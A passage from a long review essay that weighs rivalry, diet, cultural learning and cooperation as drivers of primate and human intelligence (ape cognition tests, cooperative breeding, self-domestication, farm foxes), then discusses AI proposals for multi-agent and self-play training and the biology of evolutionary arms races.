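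| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children were ahead only on the social tasks, and their biggest advantage was in copying. Chimpanzees were much better than the children at using a stick.

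The test may have favored the children, however, because the demonstrator was human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that this affected apes' performance on such tasks. They also suggest that humans may have a general talent for reasoning about things they cannot see, including other minds, because children did better than apes on a few physical tasks that required inferring a hidden cause, such as working out where a reward was from the noise it made.

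Later studies gave the same tests to other primates. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons scored much like apes, although apes have larger brains. According to *The lemur baseline*, those monkeys and three kinds of lemur all failed the copying task. Yet wild long-tailed macaques have local traditions of handling stones, which suggests they learn from each other. An animal may score low only because it has trouble learning from a person or handling the equipment.

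Orangutans can be used to test, without a comparison to humans, whether opportunities to learn from others select for better learning of every kind. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more of these opportunities. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found that the Sumatrans were also better at solving problems in zoos, where the two species live in similar conditions. This fits the idea, but a comparison of two species is a single data point.

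None of these results rules out rivalry as a cause of intelligence. Working out what someone intends is as useful for cheating an expert as for copying one. Herrmann and colleagues present their hypothesis as an extension of the social intelligence hypothesis.

### Copying a player or outwitting a partner

Baimel and colleagues designed a game in which copying and strategy would lead children to make different choices. The child divides four stickers between two baskets, an adult partner takes one basket, and the child keeps the other. If the partner is greedy and always takes the fuller basket, the child does best by putting two stickers in each. If the partner is generous and always takes the emptier one, the child does better by putting three in one basket and one in the other.

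The 280 children, aged three to seven and living in the Vancouver area, first watched two adults play three rounds. Each child saw one of four demonstrations, including one in which a box hid the adults' choices. The child then replaced the adult who had been dividing the stickers and played four rounds against the same partner.

| What the child had seen | Children who divided the stickers evenly in round one |
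|---|---|
| Choices hidden by a box | 62% |
| Even division | 91% |
| Uneven division, greedy partner | 28% |
| Uneven division, generous partner | 28% |

The children treated the greedy and generous partners alike and did what the adult before them had done, although this lost them stickers when the partner was greedy. They would have done better to divide the stickers evenly with the greedy partner and unevenly with the generous one, but they moved only slightly toward those choices over the four rounds.

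The adult dividing the stickers also performed several pointless actions, such as tapping each sticker twice and shuffling them. Children who were better at understanding other people's thoughts copied fewer of these actions, but they were not reliably better at winning stickers. Baimel and colleagues conclude that children use their understanding of other minds more to learn from people than to outwit them.

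The experiment supports the cultural view, but not decisively. Baimel and colleagues tried to encourage strategic play by presenting the task as a game and using a stranger as the partner. But the demonstration also taught the children how to play, so they may have taken the uneven split as part of the rules. The adult they had watched stayed in the room, which can make children more likely to imitate. Children may also begin by copying and become more strategic as adults, when they compete for mates and status. The study cannot show whether copying or strategic thinking mattered more for the evolution of the brain.

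### Knowledge as a weapon

Defenders of the social account can accept much of this evidence and point out that knowledge is also useful against rivals. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, simulated animals that learn two main kinds of skill from each other. Hunting skills increase the group's food supply, while "Machiavellian tricks" increase an individual's share of it. Memory is limited, so an animal that knows many tricks has less room for hunting skills. Runaway growth in brains and culture was more likely when some skills helped the individual and others helped the group.

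In this simulation, even hunting skills can help one group at another's expense. The environment supplies a fixed amount of food, and when there is not enough for everyone, groups receive it in proportion to their hunting effort. If there are 3,000 units of food and two groups have efforts of 2,000 and 4,000, they get 1,000 and 2,000 units. If both groups become twice as good at hunting, their shares stay the same. Each group has to keep learning to maintain its share, as in Van Valen's Red Queen, but the improvements spread by copying as well as through genes.

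Learning from others also takes social skill. A learner has to be tolerated by an expert, pay attention to the right things and work out what the expert is trying to do. Muthukrishna and colleagues allow that competition may have improved primates' understanding of other minds, and that human ancestors later used this ability for cultural learning. Competition would then help explain how they got past the barrier to cumulative culture, even if culture accounts for most of the brain growth that followed.

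Food and rivalry are also hard to separate, since animals often compete over food. Chimpanzees are better than bonobos at not reaching toward someone who has food when reaching is pointless. Rosati notes that researchers have traced this apparently social skill to chimpanzees' scarcer food and fiercer feeding competition in the wild.

The views differ most clearly over whether knowledge stays useful once everyone has it. A better way of cooking roots still feeds people after all their neighbors have learned it, but a trick for stealing food stops working once its victims know it. Only the stealing leads to an arms race, because the thief then needs a new trick. Human culture contains plenty of both kinds of knowledge.

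## The case that cooperation drove human intelligence: shared child care and self-domestication

A way of cooking roots can spread only if the people who know it let others come close and watch. Young chimpanzees and orangutans learn what to eat and how to prepare it mainly from their mothers, over five to eight years. Human children learn from many people, who often make an effort to help them.

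Two accounts of human evolution start from this difference in temperament. One holds that humans became more helpful because several adults raised each child, and the other that they became calmer because violent people left fewer descendants. Both assume that human ancestors already had an ape's considerable intelligence, and that getting along better let them do much more with it.

### Babies that had to win people over

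A chimpanzee mother carries her newborn constantly and almost never lets anyone else look after it. After early infancy, human children get about half of their care from people other than their mothers, on average across many cultures (*The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, 2017).

In cooperative breeding, group members other than the parents help to raise the young. It occurs in about 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammals, according to Hrdy and Burkart (2020), in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*. Among primates, only humans and a family of small American monkeys, the marmosets and tamarins, have helpers that provide much of the young's food. Researchers agree that human mothers get a lot of help but, as *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* (2024) notes, they disagree about whether humans count as cooperative breeders.

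The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that shared care changed what a baby had to do to survive. Mothers who relied on helpers became less single-minded about their babies, and invested more in a baby when they could count on support. A baby therefore had to keep its mother's interest and attract other people. Babies repeated the sounds and expressions that brought them food or attention, and those best at reading and pleasing adults were more likely to survive. Hrdy and Burkart suggest that this process had begun by about 2 million years ago, in *Homo erectus*.

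This idea is speculative, but marmosets and tamarins offer some parallels. Young marmosets babble, stringing together bits of adult calls for a minute or more, and adults are more likely to approach a youngster that is babbling. The babbling peaks around weaning, when the young most need food from helpers. Among golden lion tamarins in Brazil, other group members supply up to 90% of a youngster's diet near the end of weaning. At first the adults call youngsters over to take food from their hands. Later the adults call them to hidden prey and wait while the youngsters dig it out.

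This account still involves rivalry, because a baby competes with its siblings for care and may need to be more appealing than they are. Hrdy and Burkart propose that this kind of competition drove a runaway increase in plumpness, which mothers may have taken as a sign of health. Human newborns are 10–14% fat, compared with 3–4% for chimpanzees.

### Which primates give food away

If sharing child care makes a species more helpful, primates that do it should be more willing to help without being asked. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested this in 24 groups from 15 species, including three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich.

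The researchers placed a board outside each enclosure, with a food bowl at one end and a handle at the other. An animal that pulled the handle brought the food within reach of its companions. It could not take any itself, because the bowl was too far from the handle and the board slid away as soon as the animal let go.

Each group had five sessions with food and five control sessions with an empty bowl, with 70 main trials per session. Burkart and colleagues scored the groups on how often an animal delivered food in the last two food sessions, when the animals had already had plenty of chances to learn that pulling gained them nothing. They counted only animals that pulled significantly more often when the bowl held food, which ruled out those that were just playing with the handle.

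The lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6% of trials in their last regular session, while the lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered none in either of their last two. After correcting for shared ancestry, Burkart and colleagues found that the amount of care by individuals other than the mother predicted these scores best. The next best predictor, pair bonding, was 16 points worse on AICc, a measure that balances a model's fit against its complexity. A gap of 10 points is usually considered large. Cooperative hunting did worse still. The children's score was close to what the other primates' results predicted for a species with as much shared care as humans have.

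*Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) reports, however, that 11 of the 15 species in the sample were represented by a single group, so one unusually generous or selfish group could misrepresent its species. The siamang group, for example, was a family of three.

### The trouble with marmosets

This experiment measured helpfulness, which is different from intelligence, and the species with larger brains were, if anything, slightly less helpful. Marmosets and tamarins share infant care more than any other nonhuman primates, yet they have small brains for their body size.

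Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, argue that this is what one should expect. Help with child care saves a mother energy, but she could use it to have more babies, bigger babies or a longer life. Marmosets and tamarins seem to have used it to have more babies, since they reproduce faster than any other primates. They have also had plenty of time to evolve larger brains. Their ancestors split from those of capuchins and squirrel monkeys 20–22 million years ago, whereas humans and chimpanzees split only about 6 million years ago.

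Thornton and colleagues also doubt that shared care produces better teachers. Meerkats and banded mongooses both breed cooperatively, but there is strong evidence of teaching only in meerkats. Meerkats eat scorpions, which are dangerous to handle, while banded mongooses mostly eat slow or immobile prey that their young can easily learn to catch. On this view, teaching evolves when the young have something difficult to learn, and shared care alone is not enough to produce it.

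Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik, the hypothesis's main defenders alongside Hrdy, conceded that there is little evidence that shared care poses distinct mental challenges. They argued instead that tolerance and helpfulness improve performance on social tasks as a side effect, and may make larger brains possible under some conditions.

In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) explain how shared child care could have allowed humans to evolve larger brains. Primates with larger brains grow up more slowly and have fewer offspring, so beyond a certain brain size a population cannot replace its losses. This limit, the "gray ceiling", is about 665 cm³ by their estimate for primates that raise their young without help. Female gorillas' brains, at about 434 cm³, are below it, while women's, at about 1,213 cm³, are well above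 it. Helpers allowed human mothers to wean each child earlier and have the next one sooner, which kept the population going even though children took longer to mature.

This could explain why other apes' brains stopped growing, but not why human brains kept growing. For that, a larger brain had to be more useful than another baby. In Hrdy's account, it could have been, because babies that understood adults better would have received more care. On this view, the same pressure had less effect on marmosets because they had less intellect to build on. A marmoset will follow another's gaze without registering what the other sees, and it does not help more when others are watching. An ape that already had some idea of what others know and want could learn to work out what they thought of it.

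Under this argument, humans would have both the motives to cooperate and the intellect, while marmosets would have only the motives and chimpanzees only the intellect. The argument is consistent, but researchers can't check it against other species because no other living ape shares child care as much as humans do.

### Calmer humans

Domesticated animals are less aggressive than their wild relatives. A species self-domesticates when it becomes less aggressive without another species breeding it for that purpose. The anthropologist Brian Hare argues that selection in later human evolution favored friendliness within the group over aggression (as described in Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021, *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*).

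Friendliness could have made better communication possible. Apes have little reason to tell competitors where food is hidden, and most do not reliably follow a person's pointing finger to find it. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) reports that domesticated animals such as dogs do. Pointing is useful only if the person pointing is trying to help. Teaching would also have become easier once experts and learners tolerated each other. Bräuer and colleagues warn, though, that such skills often evolve separately, so a calmer temperament would not necessarily produce all of them at once.

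Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, separates two kinds of aggression to explain how humans can be unusually peaceful within their groups and still have a violent history. Reactive aggression is impulsive, such as lashing out at someone who takes your food, while proactive aggression is planned, such as an ambush. Fights within groups are 100 to 1,000 times rarer among humans than among wild chimpanzees or bonobos, so humans are unusually low in reactive aggression, though they can still be very good at planned killing.

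The primatologist Richard Wrangham dates the start of human self-domestication to shortly before 300,000 years ago. The earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less prominent brow ridges than earlier humans. Archaeologists use some of the same features to recognize domesticated animals. If this date is right, self-domestication came too late to explain most of the growth of the human brain, and could only explain how people came to use their large brains together.

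The date depends on the assumption that calmer animals tend to develop shorter faces. More direct evidence is inconclusive. One comparison that Wrangham cites found skull injuries in about 5% of both Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*, but hunting accidents may have caused many of them.

### The farm foxes

The best-known evidence that selection for tameness changes an animal's body comes from an experiment that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in the Soviet Union in 1959. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms, and bred those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into their cage. In the usual telling, within ten generations he had foxes that craved human attention, some with floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Belyaev had selected only for behavior, so the physical changes seemed to be a by-product of selection for tameness.

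Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced these foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada. Farmers there had bred foxes since the late 1800s, selecting for their coats and probably favoring calm ones, which bred better in captivity. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to Russia. Several traits that made the experiment famous, including white patches and ears slow to stand up, had already appeared in Canada.

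Some traits did become more common in the tame foxes. White patches occurred in 12% of them and 1% of the unselected foxes, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that were slow to stand up remained at about 0.2% in both groups. Lord and colleagues argue that chance could explain even the large differences, because traits can easily spread by luck in a small breeding population.

A later study of fox skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021), supports their history. The tame and unselected farm foxes differed less from each other than either group did from wild foxes, although the samples were small. Belyaev's experiment still shows that selection can make foxes much tamer in a few generations, but it is weak evidence that tameness shortens the face.

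### Whether domestication leaves a common signature

The domestication syndrome is the set of traits that domesticated animals supposedly share. Lord and colleagues doubt that it exists. They argue that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness begins, is more common in the tame population, and is most common in that population's tamest individuals. They checked foxes and seven other mammals and found no species for which the evidence met all three conditions.

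*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a 2020 letter by Wright and colleagues, objects that these conditions are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domesticated animals share, such as a smaller brain. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply that many of the comparisons behind the claim about brain size are invalid. For example, researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to be descended from domestic horses. Lord and colleagues conclude that tameness is the only trait all domesticated animals share, because it is part of the definition.

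The leading explanation for the syndrome involves the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo. These cells migrate through the body and form parts of the face, pigment cells and part of the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. According to the hypothesis, selection for tameness favors animals with fewer or slower neural crest cells because these animals have a weaker stress response. They also have shorter faces, and white patches on the feet, tail and forehead, where fewer pigment cells arrive. Wrangham cites genetic evidence that neural crest cells form and migrate more slowly in modern humans than they did in Neanderthals, partly because the gene *BAZ1B* is less active.

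Recent evidence on the hypothesis is mixed:

- If the same cells control color and stress, the two should go together, but *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* (2023) found that dogs' pigmentation did not predict their levels of the stress hormone cortisol.
- *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* (2025) examined wild relatives of chickens after eight generations of selection for tameness. The results suggest that domestic traits change together because separate genes lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited as a block, rather than because one gene affects many traits.
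- *Neural crest cell biology shapes lizard skull evolution across evolutionary time scales* (2025) is more favorable. In common wall lizards, bones that develop from neural crest cells accounted for most of the skull variation associated with a set of linked changes in color, head shape and behavior. However, sexual selection drove these changes, not selection for tameness.

*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) rejects the premise and attributes the shared traits to disrupted reproduction.

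Humans may have become calmer whether or not any of this is true. But if tameness does not reliably change the skull, the short faces at Jebel Irhoud are weak evidence of temperament, and researchers lose their main evidence for when people became calmer.

### The bonobo comparison

Bonobos are the best candidate for self-domestication in the wild. They live south of the Congo River and chimpanzees live north of it, and the two species separated between 0.9 and 2.1 million years ago. Male bonobos are much less aggressive than male chimpanzees. Bonobos also have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains, and they play more.

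Hare, Wrangham and a colleague have suggested that bonobos' self-domestication began when their ancestors had more to eat. There are no gorillas south of the Congo River, so the ancestors of bonobos could eat plants that gorillas would otherwise have taken. Females could then spend more time together and defend each other against violent males, who fathered fewer offspring as a result. Female bonobos still join forces against aggressive males, but nobody has found a way to test the rest of the explanation.

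The two accounts of human cooperation also lead to different predictions about bonobos. Bonobos should share food readily if tolerance makes animals generous, but not if generosity comes from shared child care, since bonobo mothers raise their young without much help. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) gave 13 captive bonobos Burkart's food-board test and a second task in which they could choose to give others food. The adults did not help in either. This result favors the child-care account, although the study covered only one group, and suggests that a species can become much calmer without becoming helpful in the way humans are.

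### Killing the bully

Something must have made aggression a disadvantage for human males too. Wrangham compares nine explanations, including shared child care and women choosing gentler partners. He objects that women could not have had much choice while violent men could still coerce them. He also notes that earlier human species probably shared child care, so it cannot explain why only *Homo sapiens* changed.

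Wrangham's preferred explanation builds on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. In many hunter-gatherer societies, no man dominates the others by force. The others may ridicule or exile men who try, and they kill them if nothing else works. Often the group agrees on the killing beforehand, and a relative of the victim carries it out by ambush. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, argues that this became possible when language was good enough for people to plan together. A group of weaker men could then kill the strongest one at little risk. In his account, men with violent tempers left fewer descendants, and because the same coalition could kill anybody, it also became dangerous to seem selfish or to break the group's rules. Greater tolerance and better language made further plots easier, and some AI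 researchers have since taken up this feedback loop.

Chimpanzees also gang up on members of their own group, but with different results. Wrangham reviewed 13 such attacks on males. The dominant male was among the attackers in six and the victim in only three, and whoever led the attack generally ended up dominant. In at least some cases, the attackers took advantage of a fight that had already started. It seems that without language, a gang of chimpanzees replaces one bully with another or helps the current one stay in power.

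The weakest point of the self-domestication argument is the lack of direct evidence for how often early humans executed each other or how well they could talk 300,000 years ago. Wrangham rules out better weapons as the trigger because people already had good spears 400,000 years ago, but he has no comparable record of language.

Even if Wrangham is right, cooperation did not fully replace rivalry. The plotters have to judge who can keep a secret, agree on a target and act normally until the attack. The bully survives if he notices the plot in time or has loyal allies. Wrangham assumes that the plotters give him no chance to form his own coalition, but this requires them to be better at politics than he is. If potential victims became better at detecting plots, plotters would have to become better at hiding them, creating an arms race in the skills that the Machiavellian account emphasizes.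 Executions would remove men who lost their tempers or bullied others openly, but they could spare a patient schemer who stayed popular.

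## How AI researchers turned the rivalry argument into a training proposal

In a paper on machine learning, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind combined arms races, Humphrey's account of rivalry, and cumulative culture with Wrangham's loop, in which better language helps people restrain bullies and calmer people develop better language. They argued that AI agents might keep improving if they learned in groups, because each agent would keep giving the others something new to learn.

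### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a wide range of complex environments. On this definition, an agent can become more intelligent only if it has more, and more varied, environments to adapt to. Researchers hand-built virtual mazes, rough terrain to forage across and memory tests borrowed from psychology, which took work similar to designing a video game. As in one-player Go, an agent that had mastered its environment had nothing more to learn. Leibo and colleagues call this shortage of good problems the "problem problem".

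Leibo and colleagues propose that organisms set each other increasingly hard problems without anyone designing them, because an innovation in one species changes the environment of the rest. Early photosynthesizers, for example, released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which allowed organisms that depend on oxygen for energy to evolve. Human societies also keep changing their rules, so people have to adapt to keep up. Neither example is an arms race, so the proposal covered more than rivalry from the start.

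### Exploration by exploitation

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a useful behavior only after the agent has tried it. An agent that moves at random will almost never build a shelter, so it rarely receives the reward that would teach it to build one. The usual remedy is to make the agent spend some time exploring, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. But this leaves less time for exploiting what it already knows.

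A changing environment can produce new behavior without that trade-off. Suppose two agents gather apples in a simulated orchard, and one always goes to the nearest tree. If the other learns to get there first, the nearest tree becomes a poor choice, and ordinary learning pushes the first agent toward farther trees or blocking its rival's path. The agent explores new behavior while trying only to collect apples. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation.

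The researchers also distinguish choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Deciding to block a rival is a single choice, but the agent then has to learn a long sequence of movements to do it. Each time the rival changes strategy, the agent may have to learn a new sequence. Doing so can push it out of a mediocre habit that no small change would have improved.

### Challenges from rivals and from within

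Some challenges come from outside the adapting unit, as when a chess opponent finds a reply to a player's favorite opening. Leibo and colleagues cite Dawkins and Krebs's *Arms races between and within species* for the idea that such challenges can form a long sequence in which both sides improve.

Dawkins and Krebs argue that arms races can escalate, but not that they must escalate forever. They list several other possible outcomes. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum that keeps the other from reaching its own. Both may settle into an arrangement that suits them, as flowers and bees perhaps have. The race may also cycle indefinitely. They add that they do not mean to attribute most evolutionary change to arms races.

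Leibo and colleagues rely on Humphrey to get from arms races to the human mind. They describe a theory in which people needed to manipulate others to climb a dominance hierarchy, and intelligence rose until anatomy prevented brains from growing further. They present this as one theory among several. Their version is narrower than Humphrey's because it leaves out the time lost to disputes, which he expected to halt the rise in intelligence, and the sympathy that he thought tempers rivalry. Training agents purely to beat each other therefore reproduces only part of his account.

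Other challenges come from inside a unit made of smaller ones, such as a body made of cells or a society made of people. In a shared fishery, each crew gains by catching more, but all the crews suffer if the fish run out. A crew that holds back just leaves more fish for the others. The community can agree to punish overfishing, but each crew would rather leave the punishing to someone else. If the community hires inspectors, someone has to check their work. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one such problem always creates another, so failures of cooperation can also generate an autocurriculum. They cite a 2018 simulation in which some learning agents began to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource.

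Competition between groups connects the two kinds of challenge because pressure from rival groups can help resolve conflicts within a group, as in Alexander's account of early humans.

### Two concessions and two remedies

Leibo and colleagues concede that autocurricula may cycle, with agents learning and unlearning the same things. They also concede that the mechanism is not specific to humans, so they have to explain, as Alexander did, why other apes did not develop human-like minds.

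Leibo and colleagues argue that humans avoid the cycles that forgetting causes because they have an exceptionally long cultural memory. But memory does not create new challenges. People who remember all three moves in rock-paper-scissors can stop cycling by choosing among them at random, and then they have nothing left to learn. The researchers therefore describe two loops, each pairing a source of challenges with a way of keeping the solutions.

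In the cumulative-culture loop, a growing population competes for limited resources, which encourages people to innovate. Others copy the innovations that work, so more people survive and the population grows again. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill when one master artisan dies. The loop can continue until the environment cannot support more people and no innovation changes that.

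The self-domestication loop is close to Wrangham's. Leibo and colleagues start it with a growing population, which gives people more chances to live off others' work or bully them, and add that gossip helps groups decide whom to punish. They suggest that institutions could accumulate this way indefinitely.

With these remedies, rivals still provide some of the pressure, but accurate copying and joint punishment explain what was different about humans. The loops also share the weaknesses of the biology behind them. In the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, strong competition made cumulative culture less likely, and there is no direct evidence of early executions.

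Leibo and colleagues left open how to build either loop in a computer. Later work on copying has had mixed results. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that could watch an expert navigate a simulated world and remember what it had seen. It could learn from a single human demonstration, despite having trained without human data. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) introduced an open-ended game where exploration has significant downsides, so copying should be useful, but agents in it did not benefit from existing social-learning methods.

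### Why arms races may not be enough

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, restate the problem in terms of data. An agent that acts in a world produces its own data, but once it settles into a routine it sees the same things repeatedly and stops learning. People seem to escape this because their inventions make further inventions possible, which the paper calls compounding innovation. Leibo is one of the authors, and here arms races are only one of several sources of new data:

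- **Population pressure** pushes agents in a crowded world toward resources that others have overlooked. It often fails to produce improvements that require agents to cooperate.
- **Arms races** provide well-matched opponents. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, however, highly skilled players are left with a few strategies that beat each other in a circle.
- **Machiavellian selection** arises when animals know each other as individuals. Lasting relationships make it possible to trade favors, which rewards cheating, then detecting cheats, then evading detection.
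- **Social learning** spreads discoveries but does not make them. If inventing is costly, copiers do better than inventors, and soon there is less worth copying.
- **Major transitions** occur when units combine into a larger one, as cells did in animals. The larger unit can divide up the work and restrain conflict, but its parts tend to become simpler, because clever parts are harder to control.

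Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues count the AI systems that learned StarCraft II and Capture the Flag among the successes of this approach, but conclude that each mechanism has only partly succeeded in producing compounding innovation. They expect a system that combines all the mechanisms to do better. This is plausible, since human history included all of them, but for the same reason we cannot tell from human history which ones are unnecessary. The proposal is also hard to refute, because a failed system may just have lacked the right combination.

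Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tried one way of mixing rivalry with cooperation. They gave each agent a string of artificial genes and rewarded it partly for the success of agents with similar strings. If two agents shared three of their four genes, each received its own payoff plus three-quarters of the other's. In a test with 64 agents, pairs cooperated when they were similar enough for the benefit to outweigh the cost, which matches Hamilton's rule from biology. Rosseau and colleagues hypothesize that richer worlds would produce an arms race of strategies, but their experiments used only simple two-choice games, which could not show one.

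### Three separate claims

Three claims are easily confused but require separate evidence: that competition drove the evolution of intelligence, that it can teach machines skills, and that machines need it to become generally intelligent.

Researchers have to study living animals, fossils and models of evolution to test whether competition drove intelligence in nature. A program that becomes superhuman at chess by playing itself provides very little evidence about why human ancestors' brains grew.

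The evidence that competition can teach machines skills is much stronger. Self-play produced AlphaZero, and agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such skills carry over to other tasks. They had a small language model play itself at tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Its average score on eight reasoning tests, most of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's play in 25,000 games raised the score only to 39.7%, and training against fixed opponents failed.

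This is good evidence that an improving opponent can be useful, but the model had already learned from a large amount of text. Training on poker alone raised its score to 43.4%, and that version of poker uses only three cards, which leaves little room for a long arms race. The games may mostly have taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that self-play can also teach rules that help in only one game, such as "King beats Queen", and proposes giving more weight to reasoning that transfers.

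The claim that general intelligence requires competition has the least support. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend the related view that intelligence is inherently social, so more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and agents. One of their premises is that primate intelligence grew with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat, which the evidence on diet makes doubtful. They also report that models trained to reason produce something like a debate between several viewpoints, and that encouraging this debate makes them more accurate. But the training rewarded only correct answers, so if these debates are a kind of social reasoning, they emerged without the models having to defeat a rival.

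*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: greater scale, new algorithms, AI that improves AI, and groups of agents. Two of its authors also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Even for groups of agents, it emphasizes coordination and specialization more than rivalry. Current models learn mainly from human data and then from further training, much of it on set tasks. Yet AI has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force, so it is hard to argue that every advanced intellectual ability requires training against rivals. Competition may still become important once developers run short of good human data. *From AGI to ASI* lists self-play, simulations and other kinds of synthetic data as possible sources of more.

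### What each view predicts for training

The biologists' views about animals have different implications for competitive training. If rivals drove intelligence, the quality of the opposition should matter most. Agents with improving opponents should keep gaining ability long after agents with fixed tasks have stopped. Their skills should also be useful outside the contest, since Humphrey thought that the intelligence people evolved for social life later produced philosophy and science. Agents that keep repeating the same strategies, or that master one game and get no better at anything else, would count against this view.

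If food and learned skills drove intelligence, progress should depend more on how much there is to discover and how well agents preserve what they learn than on rivalry. An agent alone in a rich, changing world should make progress, while self-play in a simple world should soon stall. On the cultural version of this view, an agent that starts with a large store of human knowledge should easily overtake one that starts with only opponents. Intense competition might even slow progress by favoring agents that learn alone.

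If cooperation was decisive, rewarding agents only for beating each other should discourage them from sharing what they find. Agents with partly shared rewards should build on each other's discoveries faster than equally able agents that are all rivals. Judging by the marmosets, though, shared rewards may do little for agents with limited abilities. Contests between teams could still work well, but the theory of rival coalitions predicts that too. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to vary how strongly the teams compete while keeping cooperation within them the same, and then do the reverse.

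## What arms races between and within species produce

The case for competitive training depends on the assumption that rivals who keep responding to each other will tend to become more intelligent. Biologists have studied many arms races in detail, and most have produced other traits, such as poison, armor or speed.

### Who races against whom

Dawkins and Krebs classify arms races by whether the opponents belong to the same species or different ones, and by whether the race is symmetric or asymmetric. In a symmetric race both sides improve the same ability, whereas in an asymmetric race one side may improve its attack while the other improves its defense.

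| | Between species | Within a species |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks | Queen and worker ants in conflict over which young to raise |
| Symmetric | Competing species (probably unimportant) | Males fighting other males |

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests. The hosts are good at detecting cuckoo eggs but bad at detecting cuckoo chicks. Dawkins and Krebs think this is less mysterious if selection is stronger on cuckoos than on hosts. A cuckoo chick that fails to fool its hosts dies, while hosts that are fooled lose one brood and can breed again.

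Dawkins and Krebs doubt that symmetric races between species matter much, because competing species tend to diverge, for example by eating different foods. Members of the same species can't avoid competing with each other as easily, so fights between males may help explain Cope's rule, the tendency of many lineages to evolve larger bodies over time. Humphrey's scheming monkeys are also in a symmetric race within a species, but their race improves social skill.

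Dawkins and Krebs list extinction as one way an arms race can end, and a race within a species can endanger that species. *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008) quotes their suggestion that a runaway race "might eventually hasten extinction of the lineage".

### The life-dinner principle

According to Dawkins and Krebs's life-dinner principle, selection is usually stronger on the prey than on the predator, because a rabbit that loses a race against a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. The prey should therefore be ahead if all else is equal. A fox that keeps losing will starve, but it may have had cubs by then.

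All else is often not equal. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, modeled the principle and found that the numbers of predators and prey can easily reverse it. Every fox has to catch rabbits, but if foxes are rare, many rabbits will never have to outrun one. In their first model, selection is stronger on the prey only if

(predator deaths from hunger) / (other predator deaths) < (prey deaths from predation) / (other prey deaths)

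If hunger causes 30% of fox deaths and foxes cause 20% of rabbit deaths, selection is stronger on the foxes. A rabbit's risk of being killed by a fox falls as rabbits become more numerous. If ten foxes each kill 50 rabbits a year, that risk is about 10% a year in a population of 5,000 rabbits but only 1% in a population of 50,000.

In McLean and colleagues' second model, running speed evolves in both species. Often both keep getting faster at the same rate, so the share of attacks that succeed stays constant. Prey gain the advantage when they are not much more numerous than their predators, and predators gain it when prey greatly outnumber them. If one side gets far ahead, selection weakens on both, because a slightly faster rabbit gains nothing if the fox still catches it. An arms race can therefore slow before either side reaches a physical limit. The model omits the disadvantages of being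 fast, which in nature would slow the race further.

### Shells and claws

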